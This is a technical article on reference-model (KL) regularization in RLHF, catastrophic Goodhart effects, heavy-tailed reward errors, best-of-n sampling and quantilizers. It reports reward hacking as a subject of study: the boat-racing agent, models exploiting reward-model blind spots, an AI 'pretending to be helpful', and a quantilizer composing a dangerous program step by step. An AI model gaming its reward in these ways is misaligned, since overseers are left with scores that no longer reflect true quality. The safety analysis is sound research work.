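# Reference-model regularization as a defense against catastrophic Goodhart effects

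## Proxy rewards, reference models and tails

Reference-model regularization is a technique for training an AI model on a reward that its designers know is imperfect. It keeps the model close to a second, fixed model, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the two models' behavior diverges. It is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. The technique appeals partly as a safety measure, because if the fixed model behaves acceptably, a model that stays close to it should too. Whether it does depends on what "close" means and how wrong the reward can be.

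### Proxy reward, true utility and error

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behavior to raise a numerical score. Designers can rarely write down a score that captures everything they want, so they use a stand-in. Take any outcome, such as a single reply from a chatbot. Its proxy reward, U, is the measurable score that training maximizes. Its true utility, V, is how good the outcome really is by the designers' lights. The error, X, is the difference between them, so that

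U = V + X.

Only U is available during training. A reply with U = 10 might be excellent (V = 10, X = 0) or worthless (V = 0, X = 10), and training makes both kinds of reply more likely.

This is the setting of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case, in which an agent trained to play a boat-racing video game reached a high score without completing the course. Its proxy reward was high despite its low true utility because the error was large.

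Language models show milder forms of the same thing. Lambert mentions long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens (word fragments) that a model repeats because a quirk of the scoring favors them. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which proxy reward still rises but true utility falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized model gets better at earning proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't quite match true utility.

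### The reference model

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers to instructions. In RLHF, they also collect human judgments of the model's replies and train a separate reward model to predict those judgments. The reward model's score serves as U. The language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

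A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and a language model is a policy over replies. Here π is the trained policy and π0 is the reference model, the fixed policy that training keeps π close to. Lambert writes that the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model from the step before, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference model contributes fluency, a tendency to follow instructions, and a built-in bias toward reasonable responses. A policy that drifts too far from it during training can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, or mathematical reasoning that reads smoothly but is badly wrong.

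According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of the restraint is to limit the damage from reward errors. A reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data, so the policy should keep producing text of that kind. As of 2026, most RLHF systems still include such a restraint, though Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that several recent recipes for tool-using agents have dropped it.

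### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π0:

D = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. To estimate it, developers generate text with the trained model, compute the log-probability of that text under both models, subtract, and average over many samples. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. An outcome that π makes e (about 2.72) times likelier than π0 does adds one nat to the tally each time it occurs.

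The average is over what the trained policy does, and this direction matters. If the reference model gives two kinds of reply, half the time each, and training eliminates one kind, every surviving reply becomes twice as likely, so D is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the average were over the reference model's replies instead, the divergence would be infinite, because half of those replies now have probability zero under the trained policy. In the direction that RLHF uses, the penalty for dropping old behavior is therefore fairly small. The penalty is large for behavior that π produces often and π0 almost never produces, and it is infinite if π produces anything that is impossible under π0.

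"Often" is the important word there. Take an outcome that the reference model produces one time in a million, and suppose training raises its probability from p to α while scaling everything else down in proportion. The cost is

D = α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log( (1 − α)/(1 − p) ).

Suppose an outcome appears in one in a million of the reference model's replies. Making it certain (α = 1) produces a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the reference model. Raising its probability to 1% produces only about 0.08 nats. The outcome is then 10,000 times more likely than before, a log ratio of 9.2 nats, but it occurs in only one reply out of a hundred, so it adds 0.092 nats to the average. The other replies become slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.01 nats. The total is roughly an eighth of the KL divergence produced by dropping half the model's replies.

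The KL divergence needed to produce an outcome at a given rate grows only logarithmically as the outcome becomes rarer under the reference model. Producing a one-in-a-trillion outcome 1% of the time requires 0.22 nats. But one exact passage of several hundred words can have a reference probability near exp(−1000), and producing it 1% of the time requires almost 10 nats. The required divergence therefore depends greatly on whether the outcome is a single string or a broad kind of behavior that many strings would carry out.

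### Penalties, budgets and exponential tilting

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

E[U] − βD,

where E[U] is the average proxy reward under π and β is the penalty coefficient, the amount of reward that each nat costs. This problem has an exact solution, known as exponential tilting. Multiply each outcome's reference probability by exp(U/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

τ(y) = π0(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(U/β) under π0.

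The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the formula gives U(y) = β log(τ(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

E[U] − βD = β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from τ).

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π = τ, and its value is β log Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this for any finite set of outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, Z must also be finite, a condition that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states explicitly. Some papers write β for what others write as 1/β, which reverses the meaning of a "large β".

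Suppose that an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model earns R more proxy reward than every other outcome, and that the others all earn the same. The tilted policy produces this outcome about 0.015% of the time if R is 5β, 2.2% at 10β, about half the time at 13.8β, and 99.8% at 20β. A penalty therefore protects well against modest errors on rare outcomes, but very little against errors that are large compared with β times the outcome's rarity in nats.

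Actual training only approximates the tilted policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls tilting "an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning", and a real run can stop well short of the tilted policy or end at a different one. The formula describes the objective's optimum, which is the right thing to study first.

A KL budget sets a hard upper limit on D and doesn't penalize divergence below that limit. If a policy is optimal under a KL penalty and uses d nats, it is also optimal under a budget of d nats, because any policy within that budget with a higher proxy reward would also have scored better under the penalty. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the optimal policy under a budget, but under a penalty it has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the trained policy moves further from the reference model.

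Developers have mixed the two in practice. Lambert recounts that the first team to apply RLHF to language models chose a target for D and let a controller adjust β. The controller changed β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Developers who keep the penalty today mostly set a small β and keep it fixed.

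### Heavy and light tails

Whether Z is finite depends on how often extreme rewards occur, so much of the later argument relies on this condition.

The error X varies across outcomes drawn from the reference model, and the right tail of its distribution describes how quickly large positive errors become rare. The distribution is heavy-tailed if the average of exp(tX) is infinite for every t above 0, and light-tailed otherwise. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, prove that a distribution is heavy-tailed in this sense exactly when its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They illustrate the difference with the normal, exponential and Pareto (power-law) distributions.

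| Distribution of X | Chance that X exceeds 10 | Chance that X exceeds 20 | Average of exp(tX) | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | Finite for every t | Light |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Finite only for t below 1 | Light (the boundary case) |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x equal to 1/x² | 0.01 | 0.0025 | Infinite for every t above 0 | Heavy |

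If errors are normally distributed, an error of 20 is about 10^65 times less likely than an error of 10. If they follow a power law, it is four times less likely. Under this power law, doubling the size of an error always makes it about a quarter as likely, however large the error already is.

The same test applies to the proxy reward U, because Z in the tilting formula is the average of exp(tU) with t = 1/β. If U is normal under the reference model with standard deviation σ, tilting raises its average by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. A divergence of D nats therefore raises the average proxy reward by σ√(2D), which is 1.4 standard deviations for one nat and 4.5 for ten. If U is exponential with mean 1, an optimal policy exists only when β is greater than 1. If U follows a power law, Z is infinite for every β. No optimal policy then exists, however large the penalty,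 because for any policy there is another that scores better even after the KL penalty is subtracted.

Strictly speaking, no deployed language model can be in that last position. Its replies have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and their rewards are bounded, and every bounded distribution is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. This seems sensible because, although a cutoff guarantees that an optimum exists, the tilted policy can still place nearly all its probability on outcomes near the cutoff if the cutoff is far enough out.

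The tail of the reward distribution also depends on both the reward model and the reference model. The same reward model can have a light tail over a chat model's replies and a heavier one over random token strings, because the two sources produce text with extreme scores at different rates.

Developers can measure U and D during training, but they care about V, which D does not determine. For example, if the length of a model's replies follows a normal distribution, a divergence of 0.08 nats could mean that replies have grown longer by 0.4 standard deviations, or that one reply in a hundred is now something the reference model produced once in a million. There are still reasons to expect that staying close in KL keeps true outcomes acceptable, starting with the fact that the reference model imitates people whose behavior is mostly safe. But Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy tails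 even a tiny KL budget permits unlimited average proxy reward. They use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that proxy reward grows without bound while true utility ends no higher than the reference model's. If the reference model was already acceptable, the result may be only that training achieved nothing, rather than the disaster the name suggests.

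## The argument that staying close to a human-imitating model keeps optimization safe

The optimist argument has two premises:

- The reference model rarely does anything catastrophic, because it learned to imitate people and people rarely do such things.
- The KL penalty makes it expensive to produce often what the reference model produces rarely.

If both hold, training mostly reweights behavior that a person might plausibly have shown. The tuned model then has the same repertoire as a human but gives high-scoring answers more often. Errors in the reward do little harm, because the worst behavior it might favor by mistake also carries the largest penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) take the title of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* from this idea but reject it, arguing that a model that only predicts trusted people can still come to act unlike them.

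Some early evidence for the argument came in 2020, when OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize text under KL penalties of several sizes. As the penalty shrank and the models moved further from the reference model, the reward model's score kept rising, but human raters' preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The failures here were only bad summaries, though, and the optimist argument is also supposed to cover catastrophes.

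Some AI optimists don't rely on this argument. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who run a website called "AI Optimists", put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, as Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, Belrose said their case needs only "white-box optimization", meaning training that adjusts a network's internals directly, so it doesn't depend on a reference model or a KL penalty. The people who do make the KL argument are mostly researchers thinking about what RLHF does to a language model, and several of them are fairly pessimistic about AI overall.

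### Training as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) gave the argument its theoretical basis in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or splits it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect.

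With a KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted policy τ, which has the form of a Bayesian posterior. The reference model π0 acts as the prior, and exp(U/β) acts as the strength of the evidence for each outcome.

Suppose designers want inoffensive replies and set U to the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive. With β = 1, the tilted policy is the distribution of the reference model's replies given that they are inoffensive. If 80% of the reference model's replies are inoffensive, a reply that is certain to be inoffensive becomes 1.25 times as likely, and a reply with a 1% chance of being inoffensive becomes 80 times less likely. No reply can become more than 1.25 times as likely, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

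A smaller β strengthens the update. Since exp(U/β) is exp(U) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.02 has the same effect as receiving each piece of evidence fifty times.

Korbak and colleagues value this reading partly because it separates two ways to fail. Designers can choose the wrong target distribution, or training can fail to reach the right one. But the update works the same way whether or not the reward is accurate. If the reward model overrates a reply by 20β, the error counts as evidence for that reply at odds of about 500 million to one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can learn to exploit a reward model's blind spots. The human judgments behind the reward model are also noisy. In two well-known RLHF projects that the paper cites, raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

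They also mention a pattern that their theory did not explain. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had found that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to √D. Tilting a normally distributed reward produces the same pattern, so the finding is consistent with light-tailed rewards over the range those runs covered, but it provides little evidence about rewards further out.

### Principled or a stopgap

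Readers of Korbak's forum post about the work disagreed about why a model should stay close to human text. One commenter accepted the mathematics but thought closeness "more of a hack". The commenter argued that the best action is usually not random, so a well-trained policy should often settle on one answer, and that designers who want ten varied answers should reward variety. The commenter still thought a KL penalty was useful in practice because it keeps the model exploring and slows the policy's change enough for the reward model to keep up. Both uses are temporary, and a good enough reward would make them unnecessary.

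Korbak replied that web text may already be approximately aligned with human preferences, so training only has to adjust the model slightly. The reward model then has to be accurate only on text resembling what people write, which is easier. Korbak added that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly and should keep some prior. Another commenter went further and doubted that people will ever be able to give good feedback on questions as hard as whether a model is telling the truth. If they can't, the reference model would be a permanent safeguard.

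The disagreement is mostly about how accurate reward models will become. If their errors shrink toward zero, β can shrink too. But if some errors are permanent, the prior will always be needed to limit their effects, so its quality matters a great deal. Korbak's reply seems to overrate web text as a prior, since the paper itself opens by observing that language models reproduce the offensiveness, bias and dishonesty in their training data. Fine-tuning on chosen examples improves the prior, but the safety then comes from those examples as much as from human text in general.

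Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues develop the principled view most fully in *Interactions with other approaches*. They want to use language models as predictors and get useful work from them by conditioning, which means asking what text would appear if some statement were true. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces such a predictor rather than, for example, an agent pursuing the reward. They think a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if Korbak's result holds in practice.

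Hubinger and colleagues qualify this argument in several ways. Rewarding helpfulness might condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" would earn the same reward. Models trained with RLHF also tend to lose more variety than the theoretical optimum would, so they may depart from it in other ways too. The pretrained model isn't fully human-like either, because pretraining penalizes it for giving low probability to what people write, but only weakly for giving some probability to things nobody would write. They therefore suspect that some loss of variety could be good for safety.

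Staying close to the reference model's text may also fail to restrain what a model is trying to do. In the discussion of *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a commenter suggested that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence. It prevents gibberish, but a model could still write paragraphs of natural English that lead to cheating. The argument assumes that cheating is rare under the reference model, but after those paragraphs it would be an ordinary next step.

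### Whether a KL penalty is worse than filtering

A December 2022 discussion tested the argument against a simple alternative, in which developers leave the model unchanged and keep only its best outputs. The discussion began under Buck Shlegeris's post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), which describes RLHF with unaided human raters as "pretty likely to go badly", because raters will sometimes be unable to judge an action and sometimes be wrong about it.

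A commenter named davidad argued that RLHF is worse than filtering. Human raters approve of confident nonsense that looks well reasoned. In text written by people, though, looking well reasoned is somewhat correlated with being correct, and a model trained to predict that text learns the correlation. Filtering preserves the correlation because it only selects among outputs the original model wrote. Reinforcement learning can break it by strengthening whatever makes outputs look well reasoned without improving the reasoning. The term used in the discussion was *causal Goodhart*, meaning that an intervention raises the proxy without acting through the quality it used to indicate.

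Shlegeris answered that training with a KL penalty should end at the tilted policy, and that this "doesn't generally induce more causal Goodhart problems" than best-of-n. Best-of-n draws n samples from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Shlegeris asked for a second opinion and was not fully satisfied, finding the KL penalty "kind of unprincipled". A later comment qualified the claim, saying that which method does worse at a given level of reward depends on how the overseer's score and true utility vary together, so there is no general reason to expect RLHF to do worse.

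Erik Jenner gave an example that shows both what davidad feared and how the penalty addresses it. In the example, a proxy score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. Drawing a thousand samples and keeping the one with the best proxy score will usually also give high quality. Training could instead raise the average proxy score to the original 99.9th percentile without changing quality.

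Jenner noted not having considered the Bayesian result when first raising the worry. Suppose the proxy score and true quality have a correlation of 0.8. The 99.9th percentile of the proxy score is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and raising the score to that level without changing true quality requires a KL divergence of 13.3 nats. The tilted policy reaches the same proxy score with 4.8 nats and also raises true quality by 2.5 standard deviations. For a correlation of ρ, raising the proxy score alone requires 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much KL divergence as the tilted policy. The optimist argument works in this example because the correlation holds at every level of the proxy score.

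Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a model in which reinforcement learning does much worse than filtering. Its output blends three components, of which one is meant to be both true and persuasive, one only true, and one only persuasive. Training on persuasiveness can change only the components' weights. If the purely persuasive component is the most persuasive on average, it ends up with all the weight, and truthfulness falls to zero. Filtering the original model for persuasive outputs would have raised truthfulness. The model has no KL penalty, but Marks concluded that adding one would make little difference because the model cannot represent the tilted policy. Paul Christiano agreed that, with a penalty, reinforcement learning and filtering can differ in this way only if the model is limited in what it can represent. Real networks are far more flexible than this model,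 though Marks doubted that they could match the tilted policy closely.

The strongest objection came from a commenter, LawrenceC, who thought Shlegeris's claim was correct as long as the proxy has no huge upward errors. Suppose a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the adversarial one. LawrenceC wrote that with a KL penalty, it is very hard to choose a β that improves the reward without producing the adversarial sentence over and over.

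The tilting formula confirms this. Keeping the adversarial sentence to 1% of outputs requires a β of about 10,800. At that setting, training raises the average reward of the ordinary sentences only from 50 to 50.08. Raising that average to 90 would require a β of about 10, and the model would then almost always output the adversarial sentence.

LawrenceC mentioned clipping as a remedy. Suppose the designers treat every reward above 100 as exactly 100. With β = 0.5, the average reward is 99.5, the same as for filtering above 99, and the adversarial sentence appears about once in 5,000 outputs. That is twice as often as with filtering, but close enough to support Shlegeris's argument. The reference model and the type of penalty are the same as without clipping, so the ceiling on the reward accounts for the large change in the result.

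### What a limit on KL guarantees

These examples can be turned into general limits. Let q be the probability of some event under the reference model, such as "the reply contains working instructions for a weapon", and let p be its probability under the trained policy. Sorting all outcomes into two groups, those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't, can only lower the measured divergence. Therefore

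D ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

The right-hand side equals p ln(1/q), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. That entropy is at most ln 2. Dropping the middle term and rearranging gives

p ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

If an event has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference model (q = 10⁻¹²) and the divergence is 10 nats, its probability under the policy can be at most 10.69/27.63, or about 39%. This bound is nearly tight, because a policy can raise the event's probability to 38.6% and scale down all other probabilities proportionally while staying within 10 nats. The table gives the highest probability that each divergence allows, found by solving the first inequality exactly.

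| Chance of the event under π0 | D = 1 nat | D = 10 nats | D = 30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 76% | 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.3% | 39% | 100% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.45% | 4.4% | 13% |

These are weak guarantees for anything catastrophic. To guarantee that an event stays below 1% at 10 nats, its probability under the reference model must be below about 10⁻⁴³⁷. A specific long passage can be that improbable, but a broad kind of harmful behavior, which thousands of different texts could carry out, almost certainly isn't. As LawrenceC pointed out, nothing is strictly impossible under π0, because a language model gives every token some probability. Making rare behavior more likely does increase the KL divergence, but that increase alone is too small to keep most catastrophic behavior rare.

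The table shows what a policy *could* do within a given divergence. Whether training pushes it there depends on the reward, and so a limit on the reward's average error may be more useful than a limit on events. LawrenceC also observed that KL-penalized training is the best policy against a worst-case true reward, provided that the true reward is "close enough" to the proxy. A standard inequality makes this concrete. For any policy π, and any t above 0,

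average of X under π ≤ ( D + ln(average of exp(tX) under π0) ) / t.

If errors under the reference model are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the best choice of t gives a limit of s√(2D). When D is 10 nats, no policy can have an average error above 4.5 standard deviations. If true utility is also normal and independent of the error, the tilted policy always gains more proxy reward than this limit, so its true utility must rise.

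This is the strongest form of the optimist argument. It requires errors to have light tails, but catastrophic behavior need not be astronomically rare. With heavy-tailed errors, the right-hand side is infinite, so the inequality places no limit on the average error. Even with light tails, it limits only the average, so it permits a rare disaster if many slightly better replies offset it.

### What a bounded reward adds

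Suppose now that every proxy reward lies within a range of width R. The tilted policy multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(U/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(U_max/β), and Z, being an average of such terms, is at least exp(U_min/β). So the exact optimum satisfies

τ(y)/π0(y) ≤ exp(R/β).

This is a probability-ratio cap, which limits how many times more likely any outcome can be under the trained policy than under the reference model. It applies to events as well as single outcomes. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the one-in-a-trillion event has a probability of at most 2.2 in 100 million, far below 39%. In a service that sends a billion replies a day, the event would occur up to about 22 times a day, compared with about once every three years under the reference model. That may still be too often for a real catastrophe.

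The same cap implies that the optimum's divergence is at most R/β, which here is 10 nats. A divergence of 10 nats by itself limits the probability only to 39%. Knowing also that the reward is bounded and that the policy is optimal for it lowers that limit by a factor of more than ten million. In this example, the bounded reward provides much of the protection that the optimist argument attributes to staying close to the reference model. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards because a bound limits how far the update can move from the pretrained distribution.

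The argument needs only an upper bound on the reward, because the dangerous errors are those that give terrible replies very high scores. Z is always at least exp(Ū/β), where Ū is the reference model's average reward, so no outcome's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp((U_max − Ū)/β). If ordinary replies already score halfway up the range, the cap in the example falls from 22,000 to 148. Errors that give good replies very low scores don't weaken this protection unless they also lower the average.

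But the cap grows exponentially with 1/β. Halving β to 0.05 raises the cap to about 500 million and the limit on the event's probability to 1 in 2,000. At β = 0.03 the cap exceeds a trillion and no longer protects against this event. A ceiling on the reward therefore helps only if it is low compared with β. A designer who sets the ceiling high, or reduces β to get faster improvement, can lose the protection without a visible change in typical replies.

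Replacing the penalty with a KL budget can also remove this protection, even when the reward is bounded. Suppose the reward is 1 when the one-in-a-trillion event happens and 0 otherwise. Under a budget of 10 nats, the best policy produces the event 38.6% of the time, because nothing else earns reward and divergence within the budget isn't penalized. Under a penalty with β = 0.1, making the event likely would add more penalty than reward, so the best policy almost never produces it.

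Finally, the cap applies to the exact optimum, which real training only approaches. With β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 in the penalized objective, or 1% of the reward range, allows a divergence of 0.1 nats from τ (the shortfall divided by β). That is enough for an event with probability 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ under τ to rise to 0.8%. Optimization doesn't favor this increase, because the objective falls as the event becomes more common than under τ. But a developer who knows only that the objective is within 0.01 of its maximum cannot rule it out.

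## Choosing at random from the best human-like actions

A KL penalty caps the probability ratio only if the reward is bounded, and only at the exact optimum. A quantilizer has such a cap by construction. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that is told only to make money on the stock market and may crash it, because its goal doesn't mention crashes. Taylor wanted an agent that could use an incomplete goal without pursuing it to the extreme.

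### The algorithm

A quantilizer needs a reference distribution π0 over actions, a proxy reward U and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability under π0, and picks among them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities:

π(y) = π0(y)/q for actions above the cutoff, and 0 for actions below it.

An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. Suppose a person would take action A 5% of the time, B 15% and C 80%, and that A has the highest proxy reward and C the lowest. With q = 0.1, A fills half of the top 10% and B fills the rest, so the quantilizer picks each of them half the time and never picks C. The quantilizer is ten times as likely as the person to take A, and about three times as likely to take B.

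With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates π0. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the best action π0 could produce. Taylor suggested that π0 be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

The discussion under *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum introduction to the idea, describes one way to build a quantilizer from a language model. Developers sample many replies to estimate the score that only a fraction q of them reach, then keep sampling until a new reply reaches it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this takes 1/q attempts on average and produces a KL divergence of ln(1/q). For q = 0.001, the average is a thousand attempts and the divergence is 6.9 nats.

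A commenter in the same discussion worried that a superintelligent system could fill the top of the ranking with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. This wouldn't work as long as π0 is fixed, because the quota is measured in probability rather than number of options, and the variations together have only the probability that π0 gives them.

### The bound on expected cost

Let c(y) be the harm an action does that the proxy reward fails to count. It can be any function that is never negative, and the designers don't need to know it. Because π(y) is at most π0(y)/q for every action,

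average of c under π = Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π0(y)/q) c(y) = (average of c under π0) / q.

Choosing at random from the top 10% therefore does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as imitating π0, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

Suppose one in 10⁹ human-like actions is disastrous. Let c be 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, so that the average of c is the probability of disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 then takes a disastrous action at most once in 10⁶. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action scores in the top 0.1%. If disasters are no more common among high-scoring actions than among others, the rate does not rise above one in 10⁹.

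*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, states the same bound for errors in the reward. If the proxy overestimates the value of a reference action by e on average, it overestimates the value of a quantilizer's action by at most e/q on average. The overview compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably fine even though nobody has inspected the apples.

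The quantilizer also gets the most expected proxy reward of any policy that guarantees at most 1/q times the reference's expected harm, however the harm is distributed across actions. If a policy makes some action r times as likely as π0 does, and all the harm comes from that action, the policy's expected harm is r times the reference's. The guarantee therefore requires every probability ratio to be at most 1/q. Under that cap, a policy maximizes expected proxy reward by giving the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows, then the second highest, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what the quantilizer does.

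A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem, rather than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, to be Taylor's important contribution. The commenter explains that quantilization is the best one can do when all one knows about the true cost is that the base policy's expected loss is bounded. This assumption is very pessimistic, because developers usually know something about which actions are harmful. A method that uses this knowledge may get more reward at the same risk.

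### Many choices in a row

The bound of one in 10⁶ applies to a single choice. If an agent makes 10,000 choices, and each disaster comes from a single bad action, the total risk is at most 1%, compared with 0.001% for imitation. This assumes that human-like actions remain just as safe in every situation the agent reaches, including those its earlier choices created.

The bound weakens much faster when harm comes from a combination of actions. If a disaster requires three particular steps, each of which a person would take one time in a thousand, the full sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance under π0. But if each step has the highest proxy reward at its turn, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 is certain to take all three. In general, quantilizing N separate choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by (1/q)^N.

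Even a very mild quantilizer has this problem. One of Taylor's examples is a trading AI that buys or sells one share each minute, with the two equally likely under π0. Another computer happens to record the decisions as ones and zeros, and after a million of them it runs the record as a program. With q = 0.5, no single decision becomes more than twice as likely, yet the AI could write the code of a dangerous AI one bit at a time.

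Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps restores the original bound but greatly reduces performance. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and each adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the proxy reward. Choosing from the top 0.1% of whole plans improves each step by 0.34 standard deviations on average. Choosing each step from its own top 0.1% improves it by 3.4, but the cap on the plan's probability ratio rises from 1,000 to 10³⁰⁰. An answer to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* makes the same point, that chaining together a hundred 99th-percentile actions is not the same as picking a 99th-percentile policy.

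Some tasks avoid the difficulty because they involve only one choice that matters. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent in a world where the observed reward is false in some states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays there. If 100 states qualify and five are corrupt, it has a 5% chance of ending up in a corrupt one. The paper proves that the long-run loss is close to zero when corrupt states are a small fraction of the whole. But this doesn't help if one of the states is catastrophic, because the agent has to visit them all before it chooses.

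### Why the cap is stronger than a KL budget

A quantilizer with q = 0.001 caps each action's probability at 1/q = 1,000 times its probability under π0, which also limits KL divergence to 6.9 nats. A KL budget of 6.9 nats implies no such cap, because it limits only the average log ratio. Under that budget alone, a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under π0 can happen 36% of the time, rather than at most one time in a million under the quantilizer.

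The cap also holds however heavy the tails of the proxy reward are, because a quantilizer uses only how actions rank by reward. In LawrenceC's example, keeping only the sentences that scored above 99 amounted to quantilizing with q = 0.01. Raising the adversarial sentence's reward from 100,000 to a trillion would not change its chance of appearing, but would make it more likely under exponential tilting.

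Heavy tails don't make a quantilizer unsafe, but they can still make it useless. Suppose the proxy reward is true utility plus an independent error, and true utility is normal with standard deviation 1. If the error is also normal with standard deviation 1, choosing from the top 0.1% by proxy reward raises true utility by about 2.4 on average. If the error instead follows a power law, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding x, the gain is only about 0.06, because nearly all the top-ranked actions are there because of large errors rather than high true utility.

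### Best-of-n has the same kind of cap

Best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely. To be chosen, an output has to be among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. The exact formula, which Beirami and colleagues derive for rewards without ties, is

π(y) = F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the share of reference outputs that score no higher than y, and G(y) the share that score strictly lower. The difference between F and G is π0(y), and raising both to the nth power widens that difference by a factor of at most n.

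Best-of-1,000 therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.001, so a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under π0 has at most a one-in-a-million chance. Its KL divergence from π0 is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence of best-of-n never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

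Which method is better depends on whether they are compared at an equal cap or an equal KL divergence. At a cap of 1,000, the quantilizer's output has a higher proxy reward than a random reference output 99.95% of the time, compared with at most 99.90% for best-of-n. At a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, best-of-n can reach 99.90%, while the quantilizer reaches 99.86%. Developers who worry about unknown disasters should compare the methods at an equal cap, though the difference is small enough that convenience may matter more.

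A cap does not prevent overoptimization. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference outputs is ε, a cap of n means the root-mean-square error on selected outputs is at most ε√n. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.02, this limit is 0.04 for n = 4, 0.2 for n = 100, and 1, the full range of the reward, for n = 2,500. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n loses about this much in some problems. When they ran best-of-n with an imperfect reward model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n grew.

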